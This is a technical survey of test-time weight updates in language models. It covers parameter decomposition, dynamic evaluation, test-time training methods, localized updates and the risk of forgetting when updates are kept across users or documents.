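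Some side effects of an edit are necessary. If an edit moves the Autonomous University of Madrid to Sweden, an example from Hase and colleagues, a consistent model should also change its answer about the capital of the university's country, but not about the university's founding date. *Precise Localization of Memories* scores such consequences as portability, which covers other names for the subject, logical implications, and reasoning that depends on the changed fact. It separately scores answers that should stay the same as locality. An edit that does nothing gets a perfect locality score, so the paper disregards locality when the edit fails.

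In the lawyer example, suppose the opinion overrules an earlier case. The model should then change its answers about later decisions that relied on that case, even if the opinion names none of them. Updating "without side effects" therefore means avoiding only the unwanted changes, and distinguishing those from the needed ones takes knowledge of the law that neither the opinion's text nor its gradient provides.

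### Splitting the weights into components

Some of these difficulties come from treating single weights, units or layers as the parts. Parameter decomposition looks for better ones. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of components,

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

where component c reads the direction V_c in its input and writes the direction U_c to its output. A component can involve every weight in the matrix, and there can be more components than rows or columns, so concepts in superposition can have separate components. The aim is a set of components of which each input needs only a few.

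*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each batch, it keeps only the components with the highest attribution scores, according to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). The scores use gradients, which are not always accurate, according to the original paper. Each component was a full set of weights, as large as the network itself. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced these with the smaller read-write components and trained a function to estimate which ones an input needs. They still used toy models, though slightly larger ones.

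Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a complete, if small, language model. For every token, a helper network gives each component an importance g_c between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each component by a factor m_c between g_c and 1. A component with importance 1 must stay intact, while one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount or disappear. If W′(m) stands for the resulting weights, the main loss is

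D( f(x; W), f(x; W′(m)) )

where f gives the model's output probabilities and D is the KL divergence between the original and the altered output.

Training uses this loss twice, once with random factors and once with factors that an adversary chooses to do as much damage as possible. A third loss, the average over tokens of Σ_c g_c^p with p above 0, keeps the number of important components small. A fourth penalises components that are important on many tokens:

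Σ_c n_c log₂(1 + n_c), with n_c the total of g_c^p over the batch

At p = 1, a component that is fully important on 100 tokens adds about 666 to the loss before averaging. Two components that are each fully important on 50 tokens together add about 567, so splitting up a component that does two unrelated jobs lowers the loss. The fifth loss shrinks any part of W that the components leave out.

Without the adversary, the method could create a separate component for each training text, which would reproduce the right output on that text but have nothing to do with how the network works. The adversary prevents this because such components would interfere with one another when it switched on several at once. It also ensures that components that cancel each other out both count as important. If one adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one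 changes the output.

The definition handles redundancy less well. In the example with two units at 1, at least one must count as important, because otherwise the adversary could remove both, but the losses don't determine which one. Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change which components count as important, because removing a component has the same effect before and after.

The model had four layers and 67 million weights, 28 million of them outside the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. The method split the model's 24 matrices into 38,912 components, about 10,000 of which were used. A token needed 205 on average, or about 2% of those in use. If each token's components were drawn at random, 100 tokens would together use about seven-eighths of the 10,000. Tokens in real texts share many components, but a mask for the whole opinion would still include many more components than a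 mask for one token.

The word "needs" is also approximate. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the components with importance above zero, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the same as the original model's loss after 12% of its training. An adversary searching for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant components produced a KL divergence of 0.83 with 20 steps of search and 40.2 with 320. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this too fragile, but they don't want complete robustness either, since an adversary can exploit tiny effects that never matter in practice.

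The number of relevant components therefore depends on how strict the test is. For one prediction of a closing bracket, 14 components sufficed as long as each of the others stayed at its estimated importance, but they failed against an adversary. For a similar prediction two token positions earlier, a search that included an adversary kept 162. In the same case study, one component in the last attention layer was essential even though it seemed to do little besides set the usual size of the activations. A removal test would rank that component near the top, even though it would be a bad place to store a court's holding.

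Larger models are harder. In a May 2026 announcement, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) narrates, the group called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, report otherwise. They applied the method to one matrix in each of three larger models and had a language model judge whether the components were meaningful. The judge saw four texts on which a component was active and one from a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. Chance is 20%, and the judge got 20% on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B. (A pseudonymous blogger, bigsnarfdude, in *SVD and VPD*, claims to have run the method on a model with 13 billion weights, but nobody has reviewed that work.)

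Their own method got 62% and 57%. It learns a set of features that describe the model's internal activity and ties each component to one of them, so that the component is switched on exactly when its feature is active. Instead of checking the final output, it requires the active components to reproduce the output of their own matrix:

ℓ = ‖Wx − Σ_c g_c U_c V_cᵀx‖²

A second loss makes the features reconstruct the activity they describe, and an encoder limits how many are active. On Qwen-3-8B, removing the components behind a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for the earlier method. The selectivity score itself, the change in the target feature divided by the change in the others, was still only 0.053. These tests used single matrices. The largest model that Cao and colleagues decomposed in full was GPT-2 small, with 442,368 components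 across 72 matrices.

This improvement in scale comes with a weaker definition of relevance. Cao and colleagues drop the requirement that any combination of inactive components be removable, so a component counts as relevant when its feature is active. This is the first of the four definitions, applied to better parts. They also point out that one matrix usually has many possible decompositions, so the parts depend on the method. A commenter on the forum post *paper stochastic parameter decomposition* makes a related objection to the 2025 version, that when many superposed concepts pass through one linear map, the method essentially returns the whole map as a single part.

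### Training only the selected components

Bushnaq and colleagues hand-edited one component that was active at the start of emoticons, redirecting its output so that the model would complete them all as surprised faces. An adapter trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. When trained on ten examples, the adapter still did less damage than the hand edit to nearby text, but more to text in general. The researchers acknowledge they picked a favourable case and suggest a simple hand edit may be most useful when training examples are scarce.

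An undated post written at the interpretability company Goodfire, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, describes a later attempt to train selected components of the same 67-million-weight model. The aim was to destroy its ability to predict German while preserving its English. The experimenter first selected 16 components related to German and trained one number for each, which could strengthen, weaken or reverse the component. Most of the 16 responded to foreign languages in general, so a second experiment trained the number for the one component whose label mentioned only German.

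Training this one number on about four tokens of German text reduced the model's German predictions to random guessing and barely affected English. Adapters throughout the model needed 32 tokens. Neither method included any safeguard for other languages. The adapters often ruined French and Spanish, while training the single component left them almost unchanged. It did damage Italian, and further analysis suggested that the component wasn't purely German. An adapter confined to the same weight matrix still badly damaged French, Spanish and Italian. At least in this case, selecting a component protected other languages much better than selecting the matrix that contains it.

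The comparison makes the component look better than it should, because the decomposition and its labels had already used a lot of German text. The selection was also fixed before training. None of these experiments computes importance values for a new text and then updates only the components that are important for that text.

The post acknowledges a more serious limitation for the lawyer, which is that scaling existing components cannot teach the model anything really new. Scaling could strengthen what the model knows about contract law but could not add this court's new test for consent. The post proposes letting training change a component's read and write directions, but only along the directions of other chosen components. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest similarly restricted adapters, and propose expressing each gradient step in terms of the components to see what it teaches the model.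 They expect some steps to create components outside the existing set. A concept from the opinion would need such a new component if the model had nothing like it before.

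## What weight updates add to reading in context

A model can use the court's new test for consent without any new component, because the opinion that states the test is in its context window. Weight updates are therefore worth making only if they do something that reading does not. In experiments so far, weight updates have helped models predict the rest of a document. The evidence that they help a model recall the document's contents is much weaker, and it comes only from models that engineers trained to use their updates.

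### Whether the weights have to change

Suppose engineers train a language model on text with all the linear algebra removed, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. People who think real learning requires weight changes predict that the model could not solve problems that go beyond the books. The concepts build on one another, since understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. When a Transformer processes a token, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones, so the model has to work out each concept in a higher layer than the concepts it depends on. It has only a few dozen layers, and for the next token it starts again at the bottom with the same weights. A student who spends a month on the same book doesn't have to start again on every page, because her brain changes as she studies.

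Defenders of frozen models reply that stored activations can serve the same purpose, since later tokens can use the key-value cache much as they would use updated weights. The model can also write notes, and because each written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, a long chain of notes has no fixed limit on the depth of computation. If the model writes down a good explanation of what a matrix does, its early layers can then build on it. Reinforcement learning might train a model to write explanations that suit its early layers. The defenders concede that current models are bad at this.

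The critics answer that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and notes are just more text to a model that lacks the concepts. Writing a token also reduces thousands of numbers to one entry from a fixed vocabulary. Nobody appears to have run the linear algebra experiment, so both sides argue from how the architecture works and how models behave on unfamiliar problems.

The lawyer's case is easier than linear algebra. Her opinion consists mostly of concepts the model already knows and adds one or two new ones, so understanding it should take only a few stages of reasoning. The context window may well be enough for that.

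The argument about depth doesn't support every kind of weight update either. Ordinary gradient steps build on one another, so a text of 128,000 tokens in chunks of 1,000 gives 128 successive steps. Feng and colleagues update the last matrix of each feed-forward block, and the gradient in their method doesn't depend on that matrix's current value, so the hardware can compute the contributions of all chunks to a layer at once and add them up. This is fast, but the number of successive stages still depends on the number of layers, as in a frozen model.

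### One gradient step every 128 tokens

In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) measured what weight updates add to current open models that were not trained to use them. Saka, the preprint's only author, works at a company called Judicial Mind. The study used a minimal form of dynamic evaluation, in which the model reads a document in chunks of 128 tokens, can look back over only 2,048 tokens, and takes one plain gradient step after each chunk. Each step changes only the output matrices of the feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of the network, and the system resets them for each new document.

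Qwen3-1.7B's loss fell on all 98 books tested, by an average of 0.216 per token, or about 7%. Qwen3-4B's loss fell by 8% on 20 books and Gemma-4-E4B's by 5%. Both Qwen models also improved on all 100 US court opinions tested, by about 7% on average. The weights changed by only 0.1% to 0.2% of their overall size.

A longer context window lowered the loss much less than updating the weights did. On 20 of the books, the frozen Qwen3-1.7B had a loss of 3.093 with the short window and 3.091 with a window of 32,000 tokens. Updating the weights with the short window reduced the loss to 2.922. Saka concludes that attention copies from the text, while the updates shift the model's predictions towards the document's vocabulary and style.

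The timing fits this explanation. In the first tenth of the books, the loss was already 0.13 lower than the frozen model's, and in the last tenth it was 0.24 lower. The first tenth allows only about 25 updates, enough to pick up a style but probably not much of the content. Part of the gain may also come from readjusting the models to long printed prose, since today's open models are mostly tuned to follow instructions. Updating a model on one opinion and testing it on another would show how much of the gain is specific to the document.

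The updates barely helped hybrid models, in which three of every four blocks use linear attention instead of ordinary attention. The loss fell by 0.5% in Qwen3.5-4B and 0.8% in Qwen3.8-27B. At the learning rate that worked best for the ordinary Qwen models, Qwen3.5-4B got worse on all 12 books tested. Each linear attention block already takes a gradient step with every token to store a value under a key, much as the layers from Sun and Li's group do, so another step near the output adds little. The comparison with Qwen3-4B supports this explanation, but the two models come from different releases, so other differences in their training could also contribute.

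The same recipe worked on diffusion language models, which fill in masked words. It lowered the loss of an 8-billion-weight model by 8% on books and that of a 26-billion-weight model by 20%. These models needed smaller steps and a cap on the size of each update. Without the cap and with the learning rate used for ordinary models, the smaller model's loss on the first book rose from 9.3 to 41.6.

Saka also tested variations of the method on Qwen3-1.7B. Updating the first quarter of the blocks instead of the last made the loss slightly worse, while updating a group in the middle gave 83% of the benefit. Taking four smaller steps per chunk worked less well than taking one large step.

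Scaling each step by how surprising the chunk was didn't help. At a learning rate of 0.001, a constant step lowered the loss by 0.171 and a surprise-dependent one by 0.144. The scaling factor averaged about one half, and results at nearby rates suggest that a constant step of half the size would have done about as well, so knowing which chunks were surprising added nothing. The most surprising tokens in a court opinion are docket numbers, which hardly help to predict the rest of the text. Giving more weight to high-perplexity questions did help in TLM, but there the choice was among whole questions, not passages of one document.

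### Better prediction without recall

To test recall, Saka compared three conditions on the same questions. In the first, the frozen model had the whole document in context. In the second, it had only the last 2,048 tokens. In the third, the model updated its weights on the whole document and then answered with only the last 2,048 tokens in context. If the updates stored the document's content, the third condition should recover some of the accuracy lost in the second.

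| Task | Model | Whole document | Last 2,048 tokens | Last 2,048 tokens, after updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 84% | 32% | 31% |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 81% | 18% | 18% |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 39% | 11% | 12% |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 23% | 23% |
| Topic of a Supreme Court case | Qwen3.8-27B | 65% | 40% | 40% |
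| Next citation in an opinion | Qwen3.8-27B | 25% | 21% | 20% |

The updates recovered essentially nothing on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding a number hidden in a long text, or on BABILong, which hides simple facts in long documents. On LongBench-v2, a set of questions about real documents, they seemed at first to recover 5 points on 60 questions, but this fell to 1.3 points on 149 questions.

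The results for Qwen3-4B are more informative, because Qwen3.8-27B is a hybrid that the updates barely changed. The system also read in chunks of 512 tokens in these tests, so a 4,000-token document gave only about eight gradient steps.

Training on a fact for more steps does store it, but the model often fails to recall it when a question's wording or format differs from the training text. After Qwen3-4B took one step on a sentence stating a new fact, its recall on a rephrased question was 3%, the same as before. After 20 passes at a high learning rate, recall was 100% on the original wording and 50% on the rephrased question, compared with 83% when the fact was in the prompt. On another set of 100 facts, Qwen3.8-27B answered 78% of rephrased questions correctly when they used the same plain question-and-answer layout as the training text. In the model's usual chat format, recall on the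 same questions fell to 30%, compared with 80% when the fact was in the prompt.

Storing facts this way also damaged other abilities. After Qwen3-4B had learned 30 facts in sequence, its score on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. About 24 of those 38 points were lost because answers lacked the required marker. Under lenient grading the score still fell from 86% to 72%, so the model also reasoned worse. With a learning rate one-fifth as high, the GSM8K score still fell by 36 points, and the model stored less than half as much. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not fall, so a multiple-choice test alone would not have revealed the problem.

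Context distillation worked much better. Saka used a game with 24 possible rules about triples of whole numbers. A model asked yes-or-no questions until it had identified the hidden rule, and the system then tried to store that rule in the weights. After training on a sentence that stated the rule, the model could recite the rule but applied it no better than chance. For distillation, the model labelled new cases with the rule in its prompt, and the system then trained an adapter to give the same labels without the rule in the prompt.

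The score was the probability that the model ranked a case that fits the rule above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The distilled Qwen3-8B scored 0.83 over 100 games, compared with 0.84 with the rule in its prompt. A hybrid model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 0.88 both ways. The low learning rate mattered, because in a smaller test with correct labels and four times the rate, Qwen3-8B learned the rule almost perfectly, but its score for following a different rule in the prompt fell from 0.77 to 0.59.

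In a related test, distilling a rule into the late feed-forward matrices changed the GSM8K score by at most 1.5 points, even though it altered those matrices more than learning the 30 facts had. Saka concludes that the training objective, not the size of the change, determines whether general abilities survive. That seems likely, but the comparison is between one rule in a model with 8 billion weights and 30 facts in a model with 4 billion.

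For legal work, distillation depends on how well the model does with the material in its prompt. On CaseHOLD, a set of questions about court holdings, Qwen3-8B answered 69.0% correctly without help and 66.5% with solved examples in the prompt. Distilling its own judgments lowered the score to 65.5%. Training on 1,024 correct labels raised it to 77.5%, but the lawyer with one opinion doesn't have those labels.

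### Models trained to use their updates

The earlier training of those models did not prepare them for updates during use. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) change the training so that it does. Their model, TTT-E2E, can look back over 8,000 tokens and takes one gradient step on the average next-token loss after every 1,000 tokens. The step changes feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays frozen to protect earlier knowledge.

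The outer loop trains the starting weights by imitating use. It scores each chunk of a training text with weights already updated on the earlier chunks, then adjusts the starting weights to lower the average score. Dynamic evaluation has no outer loop and starts from weights trained to stay fixed. In a toy network without attention, updating such ordinary weights helped only slightly over 128 tokens, while updating weights trained with the outer loop brought the loss close to that of a Transformer with full attention.

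The largest TTT-E2E model has 3 billion weights and was trained on 164 billion tokens. On books with 128,000 tokens of context, it had a lower loss than a comparable Transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. A model with the same limited attention window as TTT-E2E but no weight updates had the highest loss in the comparison. When the window covered the whole 8,000-token text, updates still lowered the loss of a 760-million-weight model by 0.018, so they do more than compensate for a short window.

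The number of layers that can change also matters. In a network with 24 layers, updating only the last one or the last three was not enough to keep pace with full attention as texts grew longer. Updating six was enough, and updating 12 gave little further improvement. A narrow mask can therefore fail even if it selects suitable weights, because it may select too few to store the information in a long document.

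On exact recall, however, TTT-E2E did no better than the model without updates. Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in texts of different lengths and asked the models to repeat it. At 128,000 tokens, the full-attention model found it 99% of the time, TTT-E2E 6% and the short-window model without updates 7%. TTT-E2E's scores are about what the window alone would give. If the pass-key can be anywhere in the text, a window of 8,000 tokens contains it in about 6% of texts of 128,000 tokens, 25% of texts of 32,000 and 50% of texts of 16,000. TTT-E2E scored 6%, 24% and 46% at those lengths. These results contradict Saka's description of TTT-E2E as reporting better retrieval.

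TTT-E2E had lower loss than full attention throughout the text, including the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so memory can't explain all of its advantage. Most of the advantage came from early tokens, and the difference near the end of the text was small. This may be because a network that will keep adapting can start from weights suited to the text coming up next, while a frozen network needs weights that suit everything it may read.

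Other methods add weight updates to existing models and keep full attention. Feng and colleagues gave two copies of Qwen3-4B the same further training, on about 35 billion tokens, but only one copy used updates. The copy with updates scored higher on RULER at 64,000 tokens (78.7% against 74.3%) and at 128,000 (77.0% against 74.8%), and slightly lower at 4,000. Two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, gained 2.1 and 2.7 points at 64,000 tokens.

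These models can still attend to the whole text, so their scores don't show that the updates store facts. A model with a limited window is a better test. When Feng and colleagues trained 4-billion-weight models from scratch on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, updates raised the limited-window model's RULER score from 14.8% to 28.3% at 4,000 tokens and from 9.9% to 26.8% at 8,000. These results are the best evidence here that trained updates can carry specific information. But the full-attention model without updates scored higher, at 45.8% and 38.1%, and RULER includes tasks other than finding hidden words, such as counting frequent ones.

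Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, update the same matrices but change what they store. In their method, TTT-NTP, the target for each token is the network's own internal representation of the next token at the same layer, multiplied by a learned matrix. Before the model answers, the system solves for the whole update at once:

ΔW = RXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The columns of X are the inputs to W for each token in the prompt, and the columns of R are the differences between the targets and W's current outputs. The constant λ limits the size of the change. The system adds a scaled version of ΔW to W, generates the answer and then restores the original matrix.

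The inverse in the formula keeps common inputs from dominating the update. Suppose the same input, with length 1, appears 100 times with the same error and is orthogonal to all other inputs. Without the inverse, the correction would be 100 times as large as the error. With the inverse and λ = 1, the update corrects 100/101 of the error, and it corrects half the error for an input of the same length that appears only once. When Ouyang and colleagues left the inverse out, the average RULER score of Llama-3.1-8B fell to 12.6%. The table shows average scores over texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

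| Model | As released | Further training only | In-Place TTT (Feng and colleagues) | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8% | 49.9% | 51.8% | 59.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6% | 62.9% | 62.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 71.4% |

TTT-NTP is the only method in the table that improved on every released model. In-Place TTT scored below all four released models, but the further training used only 0.1 to 2 billion tokens, compared with 35 billion in the original experiments, and that training alone made three of the four models worse. The two methods also compute their updates differently during use, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of target. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-4B that varied only the target, the next token's representation scored at least about five points higher than targets that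 blend several neighbouring tokens.

The update may produce these gains by helping the model use what attention has already found. The gains probably don't come from storing the document in the weights, because the models keep full attention and the system computes the update from at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt. Three-quarters of a 32,000-token text therefore never enters the calculation directly. Ouyang and colleagues also tested the models on 215 questions about long real documents. Llama's score rose from 25.6% to 31.2%, or about 12 more correct answers, and Mistral's rose from 26.5% to 30.2%.

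They also tried qTTT, which takes gradient steps on passages from the prompt without any preparation. It raised the average RULER score by 0.2 to 0.6 points in three of the models and lowered Mistral's by 4.7 points. This agrees with Saka's finding that unprepared updates do little for recall.

### Forgetting what the input doesn't need

Updates may also help by letting the model specialize in the current input, which temporarily makes it worse at everything else. In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) propose that even large models have too little capacity to represent every concept well at once, and that training on examples close to the current input frees capacity for the few concepts that input requires.

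In the earlier example of superposition, raising an output for the respondent lowered it for sourdough and French verbs. That is a problem for a model that serves everyone, but it does no harm if the model answers only the lawyer's question and then resets.

Hübotter and colleagues formalise the idea with d₁ concepts, of which only s are active on any input. The correct output is a weighted sum of the concepts, but the model has to squeeze them into d₂ features, with d₂ much smaller than d₁. In a constructed example where the correct output is always 1, the best single set of output weights has an average squared error of

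1 − d₂/d₁

With 4,096 concepts and 512 features, the error is 0.875, barely better than the error of 1 from always answering zero. For output weights fitted only to the k training examples nearest to the input, they prove a bound on the squared error proportional to

σ² s log(d₁/s) / k

where σ² measures the noise in the labels. The number of concepts enters only through its logarithm, so the bound grows slowly even if there are far more concepts than features.

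The proof assumes that examples with similar features also share concepts, that a few concepts explain the correct outputs throughout the neighbourhood, and that local training finds a solution using few concepts. Hübotter and colleagues checked these assumptions on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an image's 512 features as 4,096 candidate concepts with only 16 active at a time. For each test image, they trained a new linear classifier on the 50 most similar training images and their labels.

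The 50 neighbours together activated about 180 concepts, but a learned mask kept only about 40 of them without losing accuracy. The masked classifier got 72.6% of test images right, the same as local training on the ordinary features, while a single classifier for all images got about 71.3%. The two local classifiers agreed in about 89% of cases. This suggests that ordinary local training also relies on a few concepts, even without an explicit mask.

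Localised updates depend on a mask that is hard to choose. When the mask kept exactly the concepts active in the test image, accuracy was 71.5%, hardly better than without local training. The learned mask, which took 50 labelled examples to find, dropped about five of the image's 16 active concepts and kept others that were active only in the image's neighbours. A mask based only on the concepts the court opinion activates could likewise include irrelevant concepts and miss useful ones.

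Another experiment showed the forgetting directly. On handwritten digits, local training raised accuracy on the test images from 98.6% to 99.0%. When ten of these local classifiers were tested on the whole test set, their accuracy averaged only 36.4%. The loss was much smaller on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 78.3% to 77.0%.

If updates help because model capacity is limited, they should help large models less. Hübotter and colleagues found this for digits, photographs and text. For text, they fine-tuned adapters in Qwen2.5 models on the 50 passages from a large training corpus most similar to the input, taking one step on each, and larger models benefited less. The largest model they could train this way had 7 billion weights, so it is uncertain how much, if at all, updates would help today's largest models.

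The account fits the lawyer's example only in part. The image classifiers in that work were trained on labelled neighbours, with only the last layer changed, whereas the legal opinion is a single text without an answer to her question. The account is a more plausible explanation for better prediction than for recall, since an update could favour legal vocabulary at the expense of recipes.

Few-shot puzzles come closer to the theory's conditions because each one provides several solved examples of a hidden rule, so a system can train on correct answers to nearly the same task. Hübotter and colleagues list abstract reasoning among the successes of test-time training and cite 2025 work on few-shot learning by Ekin Akyürek and others. These successes are evidence that updates can teach a model a rule from solved examples. The lawyer's model, however, would have to learn a rule from a text that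 states it. In Saka's game, training on a statement of the rule taught the model only to recite it.

Training on solved examples doesn't always help either. Saka trained two models on four solved CaseHOLD questions for one or ten passes, then tested them on new questions without the examples in the prompt. Qwen3.8-27B's score went from 73% to 72%, and Qwen3-4B's stayed at 58%.

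## Resetting or keeping the updates, and evaluating a model that changes

Saka's models and TTT-NTP reset to their original weights before the next document, so any damage from an update affects only one answer. A system that keeps its updates could achieve more. For example, a lawyer's model might learn over several years how her court tends to reason. But damage would also build up, and the model would no longer have the weights that were safety-tested before its release.

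### Three regimes

If the system resets after each input, how far an update spreads matters little. An update on the court opinion could ruin the model's ability to write bread recipes, but the next user would get the original weights. The local digit classifiers of Hübotter and colleagues did better on their own images despite failing on most others. A mask helps here mainly when it protects something the current answer needs, such as the ability to reason.

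A system can also keep a separate set of changes for each user or document and add them to the shared weights when that user returns. Updates made for a lawyer can then interfere only with that lawyer's own work. They can still do harm there. An update on a new opinion might distort what the model learned from an older one, or one client's confidential facts might turn up in a letter to another. Updating fewer weights also saves storage. Each adapter in Bertolissi and colleagues' experiments takes 172 megabytes, so a million users would need 172 terabytes. A single sparse update in Gupta and colleagues' experiments changes 1.38 million weights, which takes about 2.8 megabytes at two bytes per weight, although later updates would add to that.

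Finally, a system can keep every update for good, in weights that all users share. With θ₀ for the original weights, the drift after n updates is

θₙ − θ₀ = −η Σₜ mₜ ⊙ ∇ℓ(θₜ₋₁; xₜ)

As long as the straight-line approximation holds, the total shift in any other output is the sum of the shifts from the individual updates. Suppose a model updates on 1,000 legal documents, and each update shifts one score in an answer about bread by 0.01. The total shift is 10 if all the updates push in the same direction and about 0.3 if their directions are random. They would probably push in similar directions, because legal documents share a lot of vocabulary and style. A mask that cut each shift to a tenth would reduce the total from 10 to 1. If the model were reset after each document, the mask would make no difference to the answer about bread, because none of the shifts would carry over to it.

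Updates that each use a small mask can also, together, change most of a layer. At each step, Gupta and colleagues update 512 of the 16,384 memory slots in a layer. If the system chose slots at random, 100 steps would change about 96% of them. A rule that selects slots by content would reuse many of the same slots for similar texts, but a varied stream of texts would still change many different slots.

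Someone could also write inputs designed to shift the weights in a harmful direction. If the system keeps those updates and shares them across users, they would affect other users too.

### Forgetting and collapse over long streams

Researchers have known since the 1980s that a network trained on one task and then on another can lose much of its ability at the first, which they call catastrophic forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation, the 2017 method that relies on Fisher information, counters this by adding a penalty to the new loss:

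ℓ(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θ* stands for the weights after the old task, Fᵢ is the Fisher value of weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the loss if its Fisher value is 16, but only 0.00005 if its Fisher value is 0.01. The penalty acts as a soft mask, since an important weight can still move if the new task's loss falls by more than the penalty rises. Estimating the Fisher values requires data from the old task, and they become less reliable as the weights drift, because they describe the damage to the old task only near θ*.

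EATA, a 2022 method for image classifiers, applied the same penalty to test-time learning. It works like Tent but skips images that leave the classifier very uncertain or that resemble earlier ones. *RDumb* (2023) tested methods of this kind on much longer streams of corrupted images, and all but one eventually did worse than a classifier that never adapted. Its own baseline, which returned the network to its original weights at regular intervals, did at least as well as the more elaborate methods. Regular resets limit how long errors can accumulate, but they also erase everything the model has learned at test time. That matters little for a classifier adjusting to fog, but a great deal for a model that is supposed to remember court opinions. The benchmark catalogue in *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) still lists error accumulation as a separate measure for image streams, alongside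 accuracy and retention.

The older remedies for forgetting have drawbacks for language models. According to *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), rehearsing old examples may require data that are no longer available, penalties add storage and computation, and special architectures often need a component for each task. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) describes another family of methods, which force each update to be orthogonal to the directions that earlier updates used. In a linear layer, this leaves the outputs for earlier inputs unchanged, but a single long chunk of text could use up nearly all the available directions.

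### Eight methods on one model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods under a single protocol. The model goes through a series of stages, and between stages each method may change the weights, rewrite the prompt or attach a new component. After every stage, the researchers test the model on all the stages, including those it hasn't reached yet. If R(i, k) is the accuracy on stage k after training on stage i, and there are K stages, the backward transfer is

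BWT = [1/(K − 1)] Σₖ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)]

where k runs from 1 to K − 1. Suppose a model scores 60% on the first of three stages just after learning it and 50% on the second, but ends the series at 40% and 45%. Its backward transfer is then −12.5 points. A second measure, forward transfer, compares the accuracy on each stage just before training on it with the original model's accuracy.

Every method started from Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off. Two methods, GEPA and ACE, only rewrite instructions. Four others update all the weights and keep the changes, using 500 examples per stage and about 16 gradient steps. The four are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a form of self-distillation called SDFT, a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, and a method that trains the model to prefer its high-scoring answers to its low-scoring ones. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question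 and raises the probability of those with above-average reward. Cartridges freezes the model and trains a small cache for each stage. In-Place TTT, from Feng and colleagues, resets its fast weights after every input.

In the first test, the model learned tool use, then finance, then biology. GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance and then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above the original model's score on all three subjects. Cartridges and In-Place TTT mostly stayed flat or declined. The test sets were small, with 50, 128 and 68 questions, so a single tool-use question was worth two points.

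The In-Place TTT result provides little evidence about resetting itself. The fast weights reset after each input, but the researchers also trained the model for 50 steps at every stage and carried those slow weights forward. That training covered at most about 52 million tokens per stage, compared with about 35 billion in Feng and colleagues' main experiments. Fast weights that reset also can't carry a skill from one stage to the next, however well they work within a document.

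A second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, plus 50 facts that stayed the same. In the first version, many of the Wikipedia edits only changed formatting, and the scoring gave no partial credit. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 in that version, which made it seem to corrupt what the model already knew. In a cleaned version, SDFT kept the unchanged facts but failed to learn the new ones, as did SFT. GRPO and the preference method, which both use scores, reached about 0.22 on the changed facts in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the original model.

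GRPO did badly when the reward was noisy. In a third test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. GRPO's accuracy fell on both past and future years, while SDFT's rose to about 62% on future years. With 50 test reports per year, 62% is weak evidence of real skill. The researchers warn against treating the comparison as a ranking, since it uses one model and a few kinds of change.

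### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The strongest evidence here against avoiding reward comes from *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved models' existing abilities better than SFT did. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they used either SFT on supplied answers or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a reward only for success. They varied the training settings across dozens of models to compare the methods at equal performance on the new task. The models trained with GRPO kept nearly all of their ability on unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT models lost much of theirs. In mathematics, even a small improvement from SFT came with a sharp loss elsewhere.

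To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem. They trained a network on pictures of digits and clothing. For the digits, it only had to tell even from odd, so any even digit was a correct answer for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one. They then retrained it on the digits alone, which stood in for the new task. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The best predictor was the average KL divergence between the original and retrained networks' outputs on the new task:

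average over x of Σ_y p(y | x; θ₀) log [ p(y | x; θ₀) / p(y | x; θ) ]

A curve based on this number explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. Computing the number requires no data from old tasks, so a system could do it during use.

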